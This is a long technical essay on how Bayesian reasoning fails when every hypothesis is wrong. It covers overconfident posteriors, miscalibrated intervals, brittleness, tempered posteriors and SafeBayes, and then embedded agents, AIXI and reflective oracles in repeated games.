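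A random walk moves further from its starting point as time passes, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100, which corresponds to 40.5 nats. With 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, for example, the odds in favour of 0.6 are about 4 × 10^17 to 1. To keep the posterior probability of 0.6 between 1% and 99%, the number of heads has to be within five of the expected 5,000. Yang and Zhu calculate how often the posterior stays in that range:

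| Tosses | Share of data sets that leave both hypotheses above 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.76% |
| 100,000 | 2.77% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88% |

In all the other cases, she is more than 99% sure of one of two equally bad hypotheses. Before the first toss, she correctly gave heads a probability of 0.5, the average of the two biases. After 10,000 tosses, her forecast is usually close to 0.4 or 0.6. She expected the evidence to improve her forecasts, but she based that expectation on a prior that ruled out a fair coin.

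Even when one hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth, the reasoner can still be confident in the worse one after many tosses. If the two biases are 0.42 and 0.6, then 0.42 is closer and the reasoner will eventually favor it, but after 1,000 tosses the reasoner is more than 99% sure of 0.6 in 14.8% of data sets. Yang and Zhu find that such errors occur in more than 1% of data sets at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses. This happens only when the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions. When the choice is between 0.4 and 0.42, which are both too low, the strong support goes to 0.42.

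Yang and Zhu developed the theory to explain a puzzle in biology. Biologists use Bayesian methods to work out the family trees of species from their DNA, and the trees they get often have suspiciously high probabilities. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave the best-supported tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 positions in the DNA. Since then, researchers have sometimes obtained conflicting trees from the same data under different models of evolution, each with very high probability.

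Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some positions evolve faster than others, then analysed it with a model in which all positions evolve at the same rate. Combining any tree with that model gives a false hypothesis, but the one with the correct tree is nearest to the truth. They chose a difficult case, in which two branchings happened close together. With 10,000 positions, the correct tree had a posterior probability below 1% in 25.0% of the data sets, and a wrong tree had a posterior probability above 99% in 16.6%.

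*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found signs of the same problem in published research. In a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate chance variation. In 35% of the resampled data sets, one of the versions had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level, depending on the data set. The original analysis of a brain-imaging study left no doubt about which of three regions receives sound first, yet some of the resampled data sets gave conclusive support to a different region.

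Oelrich and colleagues also derived, for a simple class of models, how much the log-odds vary from one data set to another. The variation is large when the competing models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the others are not, and when they underestimate the variability of the data. The coin biases of 0.4 and 0.6 illustrate the first cause. A continuous range of biases would have included good compromises between the two.

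Bayesians can answer that the fault lies with the user, who left out the true hypothesis. Yang and Zhu regard this as a legitimate position. In the coin example, including the true hypothesis solves the problem completely. If the reasoner had given "fair" a prior of only one in a million, the odds in its favour after 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses would be more than 10^70 to 1. But this remedy requires the reasoner to think of the missing hypothesis, and biologists don't have a complete list of the ways DNA evolves, despite decades of work on better models. Yang and Zhu add that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in any method of inference.

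### Intervals of the wrong width

A misspecified model can also give the right estimate with the wrong uncertainty. Suppose someone with a flat prior measures a length n times and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, when the standard deviation is really 3. Her posterior is centred on the average measurement with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so her 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side. But the average varies around the true length with a standard deviation of 3/√n. The interval therefore contains the true length only when the average falls within 1.96/√n of it, or about 0.65 standard deviations, which happens about 49% of the time.

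The sample size cancels out of this calculation, so taking more measurements improves her estimate but leaves the 49% unchanged. The average of 900 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1 around the true length, and the posterior will eventually concentrate on the right value, as Berk's theorem implies. But her 95% interval extends only 0.065 on either side of the average, so it will still miss the true length about half the time.

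The general result comes from Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. They show that, under conditions much like those of the original theorem, the posterior still approaches a bell curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate. With one unknown, two variances matter:

posterior variance = 1/(nV)

actual variance of the estimate = J/(nV²)

V measures how sharply the KL divergence curves at its minimum. J is the variance, under the true distribution, of the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation. In a well-specified model J equals V, so the two variances agree and a 95% interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. In the example above, V is 1 and J is 9. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same kind of example to show that the intervals can be too wide or too narrow. When the true standard deviation is far below the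 assumed one, the intervals almost always contain the true value but are much wider than necessary, and when it is far above, they almost never contain it.

She could easily fix this by treating the standard deviation as unknown and learning it from the data. Other versions of the mistake are harder to notice. Suppose she has the right standard deviation but receives every measurement nine times and treats the copies as independent. Her posterior is again three times too narrow, and her intervals again contain the truth 49% of the time. Anyone who counts several reports from one source as separate evidence makes the same error. Some statisticians guard against it with a tempered posterior, in which each observation counts for less.

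### Models that are almost right

When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a model with a tiny error often leads to conclusions with only a tiny error. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 91%, and a reasoner who thinks the bag holds 100 coins also gets 91%.

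Owhadi and colleagues prove that this stability can disappear when the outcomes are continuous quantities, such as lengths. They call the result *brittleness*. Two models can be arbitrarily close and still lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, if the data are precise enough. The result depends on the definition of "close", and they consider several.

One example uses *moments*, the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Suppose a reasoner wants to know the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. She fixes her prior opinions about the first thousand moments, including the mean itself, and leaves the rest of her prior open. Among the priors that agree with all these opinions, some give a posterior estimate close to 0 and others close to 1. This remains true however many moments she specifies and however many observations she makes.

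Another definition uses *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A third, the *Prokhorov distance*, also counts two distributions as close if shifting the outcomes slightly turns one into the other. For any positive Prokhorov distance, models within that distance of the original can lead to posterior estimates as extreme as any value the original prior allowed. Under further conditions, the same holds for total variation when the reasoner is estimating the probability of an event.

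In a small example, the original model contains a range of hypotheses, some of which put most of the probability near 0 and others near 1. The only observation is 0.5, and the posterior estimate of the mean is one half. A second model changes all but one in a thousand of the hypotheses, so that each gives a very narrow interval around 0.5 a billionth of the probability it gave before. The unchanged hypotheses are those that put their probability closest to 1. The total variation distance between the two models is proportional to the width of the interval, so it can be as small as we like. But the observation falls in the interval, where the changed hypotheses now assign far less probability than the unchanged ones. The unchanged hypotheses therefore get nearly all the posterior probability, and the estimate of the mean jumps to nearly 1.

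The obvious objection is that nobody would use such a model, because placing the gap exactly where the observation fell requires seeing the data first. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst priors in a sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so this objection would rule out testing Bayesian conclusions against a range of priors at all. They also argue that such priors are not isolated cases, since there are more ways to construct them as the amount of data grows.

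They then test whether a limit on these manipulations would help. In their example, the reasoner estimates the probability that a quantity exceeds 3/4, and before the data arrive no allowed prior puts it above 0.5. If every hypothesis must give the data the same probability, the posterior estimate can't exceed 0.5 either, but she learns nothing. If the probability of the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2, the estimate can reach 0.8. With a factor of 10, it can reach 0.99. The reasoner can learn only if hypotheses give the data different probabilities, and those differences also let a change of prior alter the conclusion.

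The objection still counts against a pessimistic reading of the theorems, which describe the worst prior in a neighbourhood, not what happens to a reasoner who fixes her model before seeing any data. If each observation has a one in a million chance of landing in a gap in her hypotheses, the chance that at least one of a million observations does so is about 63%. If a hypothesis gives that gap a probability of exactly zero, a single observation there eliminates the hypothesis permanently, however well it predicted all the others.

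## When the posterior misses the best available hypothesis

By Berk's theorem, a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false will still end up with the best of them if certain regularity conditions hold. If those conditions fail, she may keep predicting much worse than one of her own hypotheses would, even if she gave that hypothesis a high prior probability.

### A crowd of lucky classifiers

Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this can continue forever. A *classifier* is a rule that predicts a label, here 0 or 1, from an input. In their construction, one good classifier errs at random on, say, 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones err on 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy 30% of examples and in effect guesses on the other 70%, independently of the other bad classifiers.

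To apply Bayes' rule, the reasoner needs hypotheses that assign probabilities, so she follows common practice and turns each classifier into a set of hypotheses of the form "this classifier errs with probability θ, whatever the input". All of these hypotheses are false, because on easy examples the input determines the label. The one closest to the truth is that the good classifier errs with probability θ = 20%.

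After 100 examples, about 70 have been hard. Each bad classifier has only a 2^(−70) chance of getting all 70 right, but there are infinitely many of them, so some do. The first is typically around number 2^70 on the list. The theorem concerns priors that fall off slowly, giving the k-th classifier a weight of roughly 1/k, so this one's prior is about 70 bits lower than the good classifier's. The good classifier has made about 20 errors, which lower its likelihood by 72 bits. The lucky classifier therefore has a slightly higher posterior. The gap grows with the data, and after 1,000 examples the leading bad classifier is about 22 bits above the good one. It is usually a different bad classifier by then, but it too will err on 35% of new examples.

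Grünwald and Langford show that when the best classifier errs 20% of the time, the Bayesian's error rate can stay close to 36% however much data she collects. This holds whether she uses the single most probable classifier or a vote of all the classifiers weighted by their posterior probabilities. They also prove an upper limit on her average error, which is low when the best classifier is very accurate. If that classifier errs on 1% of examples, the limit is about 8%.

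The data contain enough information to do better. Another method calculates an upper bound on each classifier's error rate, with a higher bound for classifiers that have less prior weight, and picks the classifier with the lowest bound. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method's error rate converges to that of the best available classifier. As the data grow, a standard version of the bound still adds about 49 percentage points to the lucky classifier's observed error rate, while the good classifier's bound falls towards 20%.

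### Fifty points that should have helped

Infinitely many independent guessers are artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. In their simplest experiment, a fair coin determines how each data point arises:

- If it lands heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1, and Y is noise with mean 0 and variance 0.05.
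- If it lands tails, the point is exactly (0, 0).

The true curve is flat, with an average Y of zero at every X. The reasoner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and each hypothesis combines one curve with one noise variance that applies at every X. Only the assumption of constant noise is false. The best hypothesis is the flat curve with a noise variance of 0.025, the average over the two kinds of points. It is the closest to the truth in KL divergence, has the lowest squared error, and correctly predicts the average size of its own errors. The prior also favours simple curves, with more than half of its probability on degree zero.

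After 100 points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the posterior nevertheless favours high-degree curves, and its average curve swings up and down with the noise. The points at (0, 0) cause this failure even though they lie exactly on the true curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, the same method did very well.

Grünwald and van Ommen also ran a version in which Y depends on four out of 50 candidate variables. According to van Ommen's *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (2015), the best hypothesis there has a squared error of 0.025, and the Bayesian forecast's error was about three times as high until the sample reached 100 points. The forecast eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 candidate variables. When the model was correct, the extra candidates made almost no difference. They therefore suspect, but have not proved, that the forecast would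 never recover with infinitely many candidates. In *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen found that the squared error rose as the sample grew in another version, which built the curves from waves.

The failures that Diaconis and Freedman discovered required a prior with very little weight near the truth, but here the best hypothesis can have any prior probability below one. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data are "evilly chosen", and the effect is smaller if the easy points scatter a little. But they also report the effect in daily temperatures from Seattle and air-pollution measurements from London.

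### Why the average looks better than its parts

A set of hypotheses is *convex* if every average of their forecasts is also in the set. The coin biases 0.4 and 0.6 on their own are not a convex set, because their average is 0.5, but all the biases from 0.4 to 0.6 are. The regression hypotheses are not convex either. The average of a narrow bell curve around −1 and another around 1 has two peaks, so it isn't a bell curve. This is what lets the posterior go wrong:

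1. Many high-degree curves with a small noise variance pass close to zero at X = 0, where half the data lie, and disagree with each other elsewhere.
2. Their average is therefore a forecast that is very confident at X = 0 and less confident at other values of X. No single hypothesis can make such a forecast, because each has the same noise variance everywhere.
3. The true noise follows the same pattern, so an average of bad curves can be nearer to the truth in KL divergence than the best single hypothesis.
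4. Bayes' rule judges each degree by the probability it gave to the data, which is the product of its averaged forecasts for one point after another. High degrees therefore gain posterior probability from forecasts that none of their curves could make alone.

Suppose the averaged forecast has a variance of 0.0025 at X = 0, a tenth of the best hypothesis's variance. Elsewhere its variance is the same as the best hypothesis's, but its curve is off by about 0.22. It gains 1.15 nats over the best hypothesis on each point at (0, 0) and loses an average of 1 nat on each of the other points. Its log loss is lower overall, although its squared error is twice as high, at 0.05 instead of 0.025.

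In the regression experiment, the Bayesian's total log loss stays well below its upper bound. In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plot, the averaged forecast had a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis until about the hundredth point. They call this *hypercompression*. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the reasoner's prior, the averaged forecast would beat that hypothesis by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). After about 90 points the lead was more than 30 nats, which would then happen less than once in ten trillion runs.

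For a single hypothesis with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

squared error / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

so among hypotheses with the same σ², the one with the lowest log loss also has the lowest squared error. The formula does not apply to an average of hypotheses. Someone who cares only about log loss, such as an engineer compressing the data, has no reason to complain about the Bayesian forecast. Someone who wants to know the curve does.

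### Giving the evidence less weight

One repair is to make each observation count for less. A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P_η(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ)^η × P(θ)

A reasoner can learn more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power η before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the reasoner never learns anything. With η = 0.5, ten coin tosses count as five. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a reasoner with a uniform prior then gives the next head a probability of 4.5/7, or 0.64, instead of the 0.67 given by Bayes' rule.

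The right exponent can fully correct some of the too-narrow intervals from the previous section. For the person who assumed a standard deviation of 1 when it was really 3, setting η = 1/9 makes the posterior three times wider, and her intervals are then correct. The same exponent works for someone who counts every measurement nine times.

The fair coin example also shows why tempering helps the posterior find the best hypothesis. Of the two biases, 0.3 and 0.8, 0.3 wins in the long run. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.3 by 8/3, and each tail multiplies them by 2/7. The average multiplier is still 1.48, because rare lucky runs for 0.8 produce enormous odds. These runs hardly matter with two hypotheses, but with a vast number of rivals, like the bad classifiers, one of them is always having such a run.

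Raising the multiplier to the power η reduces the effect of these runs, and in the coin example the average of the raised multiplier falls to 1 when η is about 0.22. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) explain the general result in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*. Suppose that for some exponent, every rival's average multiplier against the best hypothesis is at most 1. Then with any smaller exponent, the tempered posterior concentrates near the best hypothesis, as long as the prior gives enough weight to the hypotheses around it. If the model is correct, η = 1 meets the condition.

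In Grünwald and van Ommen's interpretation of this result, the tempered posterior with a small enough exponent η is identical to the ordinary posterior for a different set of hypotheses, one that contains the truth. This set replaces each hypothesis θ with the true distribution multiplied by (P_θ/P_best)^η. For the best hypothesis the factor is 1, so its counterpart is the true distribution. Constructing this set requires knowing the true distribution, but the unknown parts cancel out of Bayes' rule, so we can still compute the posterior.

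De Heide and colleagues also show that when the hypotheses are bell curves with the wrong variance, the largest safe exponent is the assumed variance divided by the true one. In the polynomial experiment, the best hypothesis assumes a variance of 0.025, but the noise away from the easy points has a variance of 0.05, which suggests an exponent of at most about one half.

### Learning the exponent

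In practice, the reasoner doesn't know how wrong her model is, so she has to choose η from the data. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm does this as follows:

1. List some candidate exponents. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
3. Calculate the log loss of every hypothesis on the new point, and average these losses using the tempered posterior as weights.
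4. Add up the averages over all the points and choose the exponent with the lowest total.

The third step averages the hypotheses' separate log losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian practice averages the forecasts first and then takes the log loss of the result. Suppose a reasoner gives equal probability to a coin's bias being 0.4 or 0.6. Her averaged forecast is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.693 nats whichever way the coin lands. The average of the separate losses is 0.714. Hypotheses that disagree can therefore produce a good averaged forecast, but they can't improve the score SafeBayes uses unless they are individually good.

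Grünwald and van Ommen first considered learning η in the usual Bayesian way, as one more unknown. This failed. The method chose exponents that were too large because it judges η by the log loss of the averaged forecast, which hypercompression makes look good. Several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model also had severe problems with these data. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the fitting, worked with squared error but not with log loss.

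SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4 in the polynomial experiment, and its curve stayed close to the true flat line. With 50 candidate variables, it needed about twice as many points to reach the same error as it did with a correct model, which one would expect when half the points carry almost no information. De Heide and colleagues found that the Bayesian lasso, a method whose prior favours small coefficients, also fitted the noise in a similar problem with 50 data points. An exponent of 0.25 prevented this overfitting.

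The main drawback of a small exponent is slower learning. The reasoner who gave a true bias of 0.6 a prior of 1/1000 needed about 343 tosses to reach even odds against "fair". With η = 0.4 she would need about 857, although her model is correct. When the model is correct, SafeBayes usually chooses a larger exponent, and in the main experiment it did only slightly worse than Bayes' rule. SafeBayes also requires far more computation, since it computes a new posterior for every candidate exponent after every observation. Van Ommen concludes that anyone interested only in log loss should keep the ordinary Bayesian forecast.

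### Four ways to choose an exponent

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested whether SafeBayes and three other ways of choosing the exponent give 95% regions that contain the right answer 95% of the time. Holmes and Walker's method matches the expected gain in information to what a correct model would give. Lyddon and colleagues' method matches the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin's method resamples the data many times and adjusts the exponent until 95% of the resulting regions contain the original estimate.

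With mild misspecification, all four usually came close to 95%. Wu and Martin also tried two severe cases. In the first, the noise in a linear regression was a hundred times larger at one end of the range than at the other. In the second, they estimated how much a medical measurement has to improve before patients tend to feel that a treatment worked, but assumed the wrong shape for the relationship between the measurement and patients' feelings. The table shows how often the nominal 95% regions contained the true values.

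| Method | Unequal noise, 100 points | Unequal noise, 400 points | Wrong shape, 100 points | Wrong shape, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

Syring and Martin's method did best with unequal noise, as expected, because it is designed to get this percentage right. Martin is also an author of the comparison. Lyddon and colleagues' method did worst because it often chose exponents well above 1, which made the posterior even narrower.

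None of the methods worked when the model assumed the wrong shape for the relationship, and more data made the results worse. The hypothesis nearest the truth still puts the threshold in the wrong place. The exponent controls the width of the posterior but barely moves its centre, so the intervals shrink around the wrong value as data accumulate.

Wu and Martin had more success with a *Gibbs posterior*, which replaces the log loss in Bayes' rule with the loss that matters for the task. Here the loss was the share of patients whose answers a given threshold predicted wrongly. With Syring and Martin's exponent, the intervals contained the true threshold 96% of the time at 400 data points, though they were almost three times as long. With SafeBayes, they contained it only 62% of the time. A Gibbs posterior is informative only about the quantity its loss function defines, so forecasting how a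 particular patient will feel would require a new analysis.

### Under-reaction and distrust

Tempering with a fixed exponent does not solve the fair-coin paradox, in which a reasoner who considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.6 becomes certain of one of them by chance. With an exponent of η = 0.4, the log-odds after 10,000 tosses still have a standard deviation of 16 nats, so she is usually almost certain of one bias. Her best forecast would be the average of the two hypotheses, so she needs a rule that keeps substantial weight on both.

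The economist Filippo Massari showed in 2025 that under-reacting to evidence can beat Bayes' rule when the model is misspecified. One simple way to under-react is to compute the new probabilities by Bayes' rule but move only a fraction λ of the way towards them. If a hypothesis gave the latest observation r times the probability that her averaged forecast did, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by r. The partial rule multiplies it by 1 − λ + λr, and the logarithm of this factor is always at least λ ln r. No weight can ever exceed one, so adding up the logarithms gives

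her total log loss ≤ total log loss of any hypothesis + (1/λ) ln(1/w)

where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. With λ = 1 this is the usual ceiling for Bayes' rule, and with half steps the ceiling on her extra loss is twice as high. In return, she gains whenever r differs from 1, which keeps happening as long as her hypotheses disagree and none of them has all the weight.

In the fair-coin case, a Bayesian who has settled on 0.4 or 0.6 loses 0.020 nats per toss compared with someone who knows the coin is fair. A reasoner who takes half steps keeps moving between the two hypotheses and loses about a third as much. Smaller steps reduce the loss further but make her slower to recognise a true hypothesis when there is one.

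Another approach keeps the posterior but changes how the agent acts on it. Giacomo Lanzani models an agent who worries that the truth is missing from her hypotheses, and who worries more the worse they fit the data. One standard way to express this distrust is to value each bet as if an adversary could change the probabilities but faced a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones.

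The reasoner who was sure of a 70% chance of tails would pay 65 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the fair coin landed tails. With moderate distrust, she values the ticket at 58 cents and declines to buy it at 65. She would still overpay at 55 cents, since the ticket is worth 50. If tails did have a 70% chance, her caution would make her refuse good bets, but in Lanzani's model her distrust falls when her hypotheses fit the data well. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed for AI alignment, goes further by having the reasoner plan for the worst case over sets of possible distributions.

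### Checking and enlarging the model

Many Bayesians would say that these repairs leave the underlying problem in place, and that a reasoner with a bad model should replace it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* defends this view. It rejects the common picture of Bayesian inference as a way to work out how probable each model is. On its account, statisticians propose a model, derive its consequences, compare them with the data, and revise the model when they don't match.

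This reply is convincing for the polynomial experiment. Anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points are in the same place, and could then let the noise variance depend on X. Van Ommen agrees that model checking is essential and that a sensible analyst would probably have chosen a different model here. But he argues that milder versions of the problem may be hard to see in real data. People also use many models that they know to be wrong, such as spam filters and programs that predict a word from the previous three, because some setting of the model performs well enough. They need a method that finds that setting even when the model is wrong. He regards SafeBayes as a narrow kind of model check that responds to failure by using a smaller exponent.

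Checking also gives up some of the appeal of Bayesian reasoning. Bayes' rule does not specify when to abandon a set of hypotheses or what to replace it with. If the reasoner chooses the replacements after seeing the data, the theorems about updating a fixed prior no longer cover the whole procedure. Someone also has to examine a feature of the data that reveals the problem, then expand the model in a way that addresses it. In the regression experiments, going from 50 candidate variables to 100 enlarged the set of hypotheses and made the forecasts worse, because the new hypotheses allowed more complicated curves but still assumed that the noise was the same everywhere.

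## Reasoners that are part of the world they model

For some reasoners whose hypotheses are all false, adding a true one is hard even in principle. A weather forecaster can treat the weather as separate from herself, but a player whose opponent is trying to predict her is part of the process that generates her data. For one of the player's hypotheses to be true, it would have to describe reasoning at least as complex as her own.

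### Too large to fit inside itself

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, study agents that are part of the environment they reason about. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of every way the environment might be, and work out the consequences of every action in each. Bayesian theory usually assumes the agent can do this. An embedded agent can't, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

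Even a program that contains a copy of its own code generally has to run that copy to find out what it will conclude. The copy then has to run a copy of its own, and so on without end. An agent could also follow a rule of doing the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do, which would make every definite prediction about its own actions false.

An embedded agent's hypotheses are therefore likely to leave out the truth, so the agent can make any of the errors that a misspecified model causes. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent has to think of new possibilities over time, whereas a Bayesian prior has to include them all from the start.

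### The agent that AIXI cannot model

In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines the universal prior with planning. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI updates on its observations by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No program can carry out these calculations exactly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program can approximate AIXI's averaged forecast from below, but not its choice of action. An environment that contains a second AIXI agent is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so the theorem that a Bayesian's forecasts converge to the truth doesn't apply to either agent.

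The real world may well be computable, but Demski and Garrabrant's worry would remain. AIXI defines ideal rationality using an agent much bigger than anything it has to learn about, so it offers little guidance to an agent smaller than its world.

AIXI also treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating her. They examine the most direct remedy, applying the universal prior to the whole record of actions and observations. But the agent's actions are still uncomputable, so the hypotheses still don't include the process that generates the record.

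Wyeth and Hutter's test case is an environment that copies each action back to the agent as its next observation. A person would spot this rule at once, but for some sequences of actions the predictor never learns it. This result is limited because the proof uses actions chosen to defeat the predictor, and the agent might never choose them itself. They also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Nobody knows whether that works for environments with randomness.

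### Two players who predict each other

Ordinary Bayesians face the same problem in games. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins the round if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, and each starts with a uniform prior over that bias. Alice's Bayes-optimal move is then to show the side Bob has shown more often, and Bob's is to show the opposite of the side Alice has shown more often.

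If both choose heads when the counts are tied, Alice plays 3 heads, then 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, with each run four longer than the last. Bob's forecast of her next move approaches 50%. Yet over the first 55 rounds, guessing that Alice will repeat her last move is right 50 times out of 54. Bob never learns this, because her moves are independent under all his hypotheses. His own moves also come in runs, and Alice never learns that either, because the best response to such hypotheses is a strategy that they exclude.

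Players avoid this trap if their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. If this holds for everyone in an infinitely repeated game, and each player maximises expected reward given her beliefs, then their forecasts of the game become accurate, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play then comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing her strategy alone.

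To use this result, we need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). In each round, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a given round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on.

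If Alice is sure that Bob will first defect in round 10, her best response is to defect from round 9, which earns her 5 in that round instead of 3, and 1 in every later round. This strategy is also in the set, and so is her best response to any other beliefs about the set. But the example covers only one game, which both players know, and leaves out nearly everything else they might do.

### Why adding strategies is not enough

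Bob could add Alice's rule for producing runs to his hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues explain that doing so would change his forecasts and therefore his best response. Alice's hypotheses may not include that response. If she adds it, her own best response changes, and Bob's hypotheses are out of date again.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many repeated games, including matching pennies, no set of strategies can satisfy all of these conditions, as Wyeth and colleagues summarise them:

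1. Each player learns to predict the other.
2. The set still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
3. For every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
4. Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies shows why the conditions conflict. If Bob's strategy is deterministic and Alice can learn to predict it, she will beat it every time, so his strategy is a terrible response to her.

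Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. A Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only when two actions have exactly the same expected reward. If we change each payoff by a tiny random amount, ties have probability zero, so neither player randomises. Foster and Young proved that the players then don't learn to predict each other and don't converge to a Nash equilibrium.

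### An oracle that can answer at random

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used a *reflective oracle* to get around these results. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program's probability of producing a certain output is above p. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle's answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

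This freedom avoids the usual paradox. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability one half, which is exactly the threshold at which random answers are allowed. A fixed-point argument shows that some oracle satisfies the requirement for all programs at once.

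Now let the set of strategies be everything that programs with access to this oracle can do. The set includes all computable strategies. It also includes a mixture of all its own members, which can serve as a player's beliefs, and a best response to those beliefs. To choose between two actions with expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the player writes a program that prints 1 with probability ½ × (1 + 0.6 − 0.5), or 0.55, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If the rewards are equal, the probability is exactly one half, and the player follows the oracle's random answer.

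Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the set, which violates the third condition because it contains a randomised strategy that no deterministic member can match in the required way. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it needs payoffs that can change by arbitrary real numbers, and the set allows only countably many games. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make the expected rewards in matching pennies tie exactly. If Alice and Bob care mainly about the next round, their play approaches independent tosses of fair coins.

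Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It concentrated on players who don't know the game and use *Thompson sampling*, repeatedly drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and acting for a while as if it were true. Their newer paper proves convergence for Bayesian players in a known repeated game, extends the oracle to more than two actions, and applies it to an agent that is uncertain of its own future strategy.

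### What the oracle costs

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but at least one such oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can estimate the oracle's answers and eventually converge on them, though it can't tell how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is better than anyone has shown for AIXI without approximation. They also consider the lack of any limit on computing time a serious weakness.

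The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes the search for a general and natural set of strategies as open, despite the progress with reflective oracles. The disagreement with the reflective-oracle work is mainly about what counts as a solution. The oracle construction proves that Bayesian players can predict each other without contradiction, but it doesn't supply hypotheses a real machine could use.

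Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each hypothesis then describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent's own choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself expects to earn 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't affect the copy's. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether evidence of this kind should guide choices, and a prior with a grain of truth doesn't resolve the dispute.

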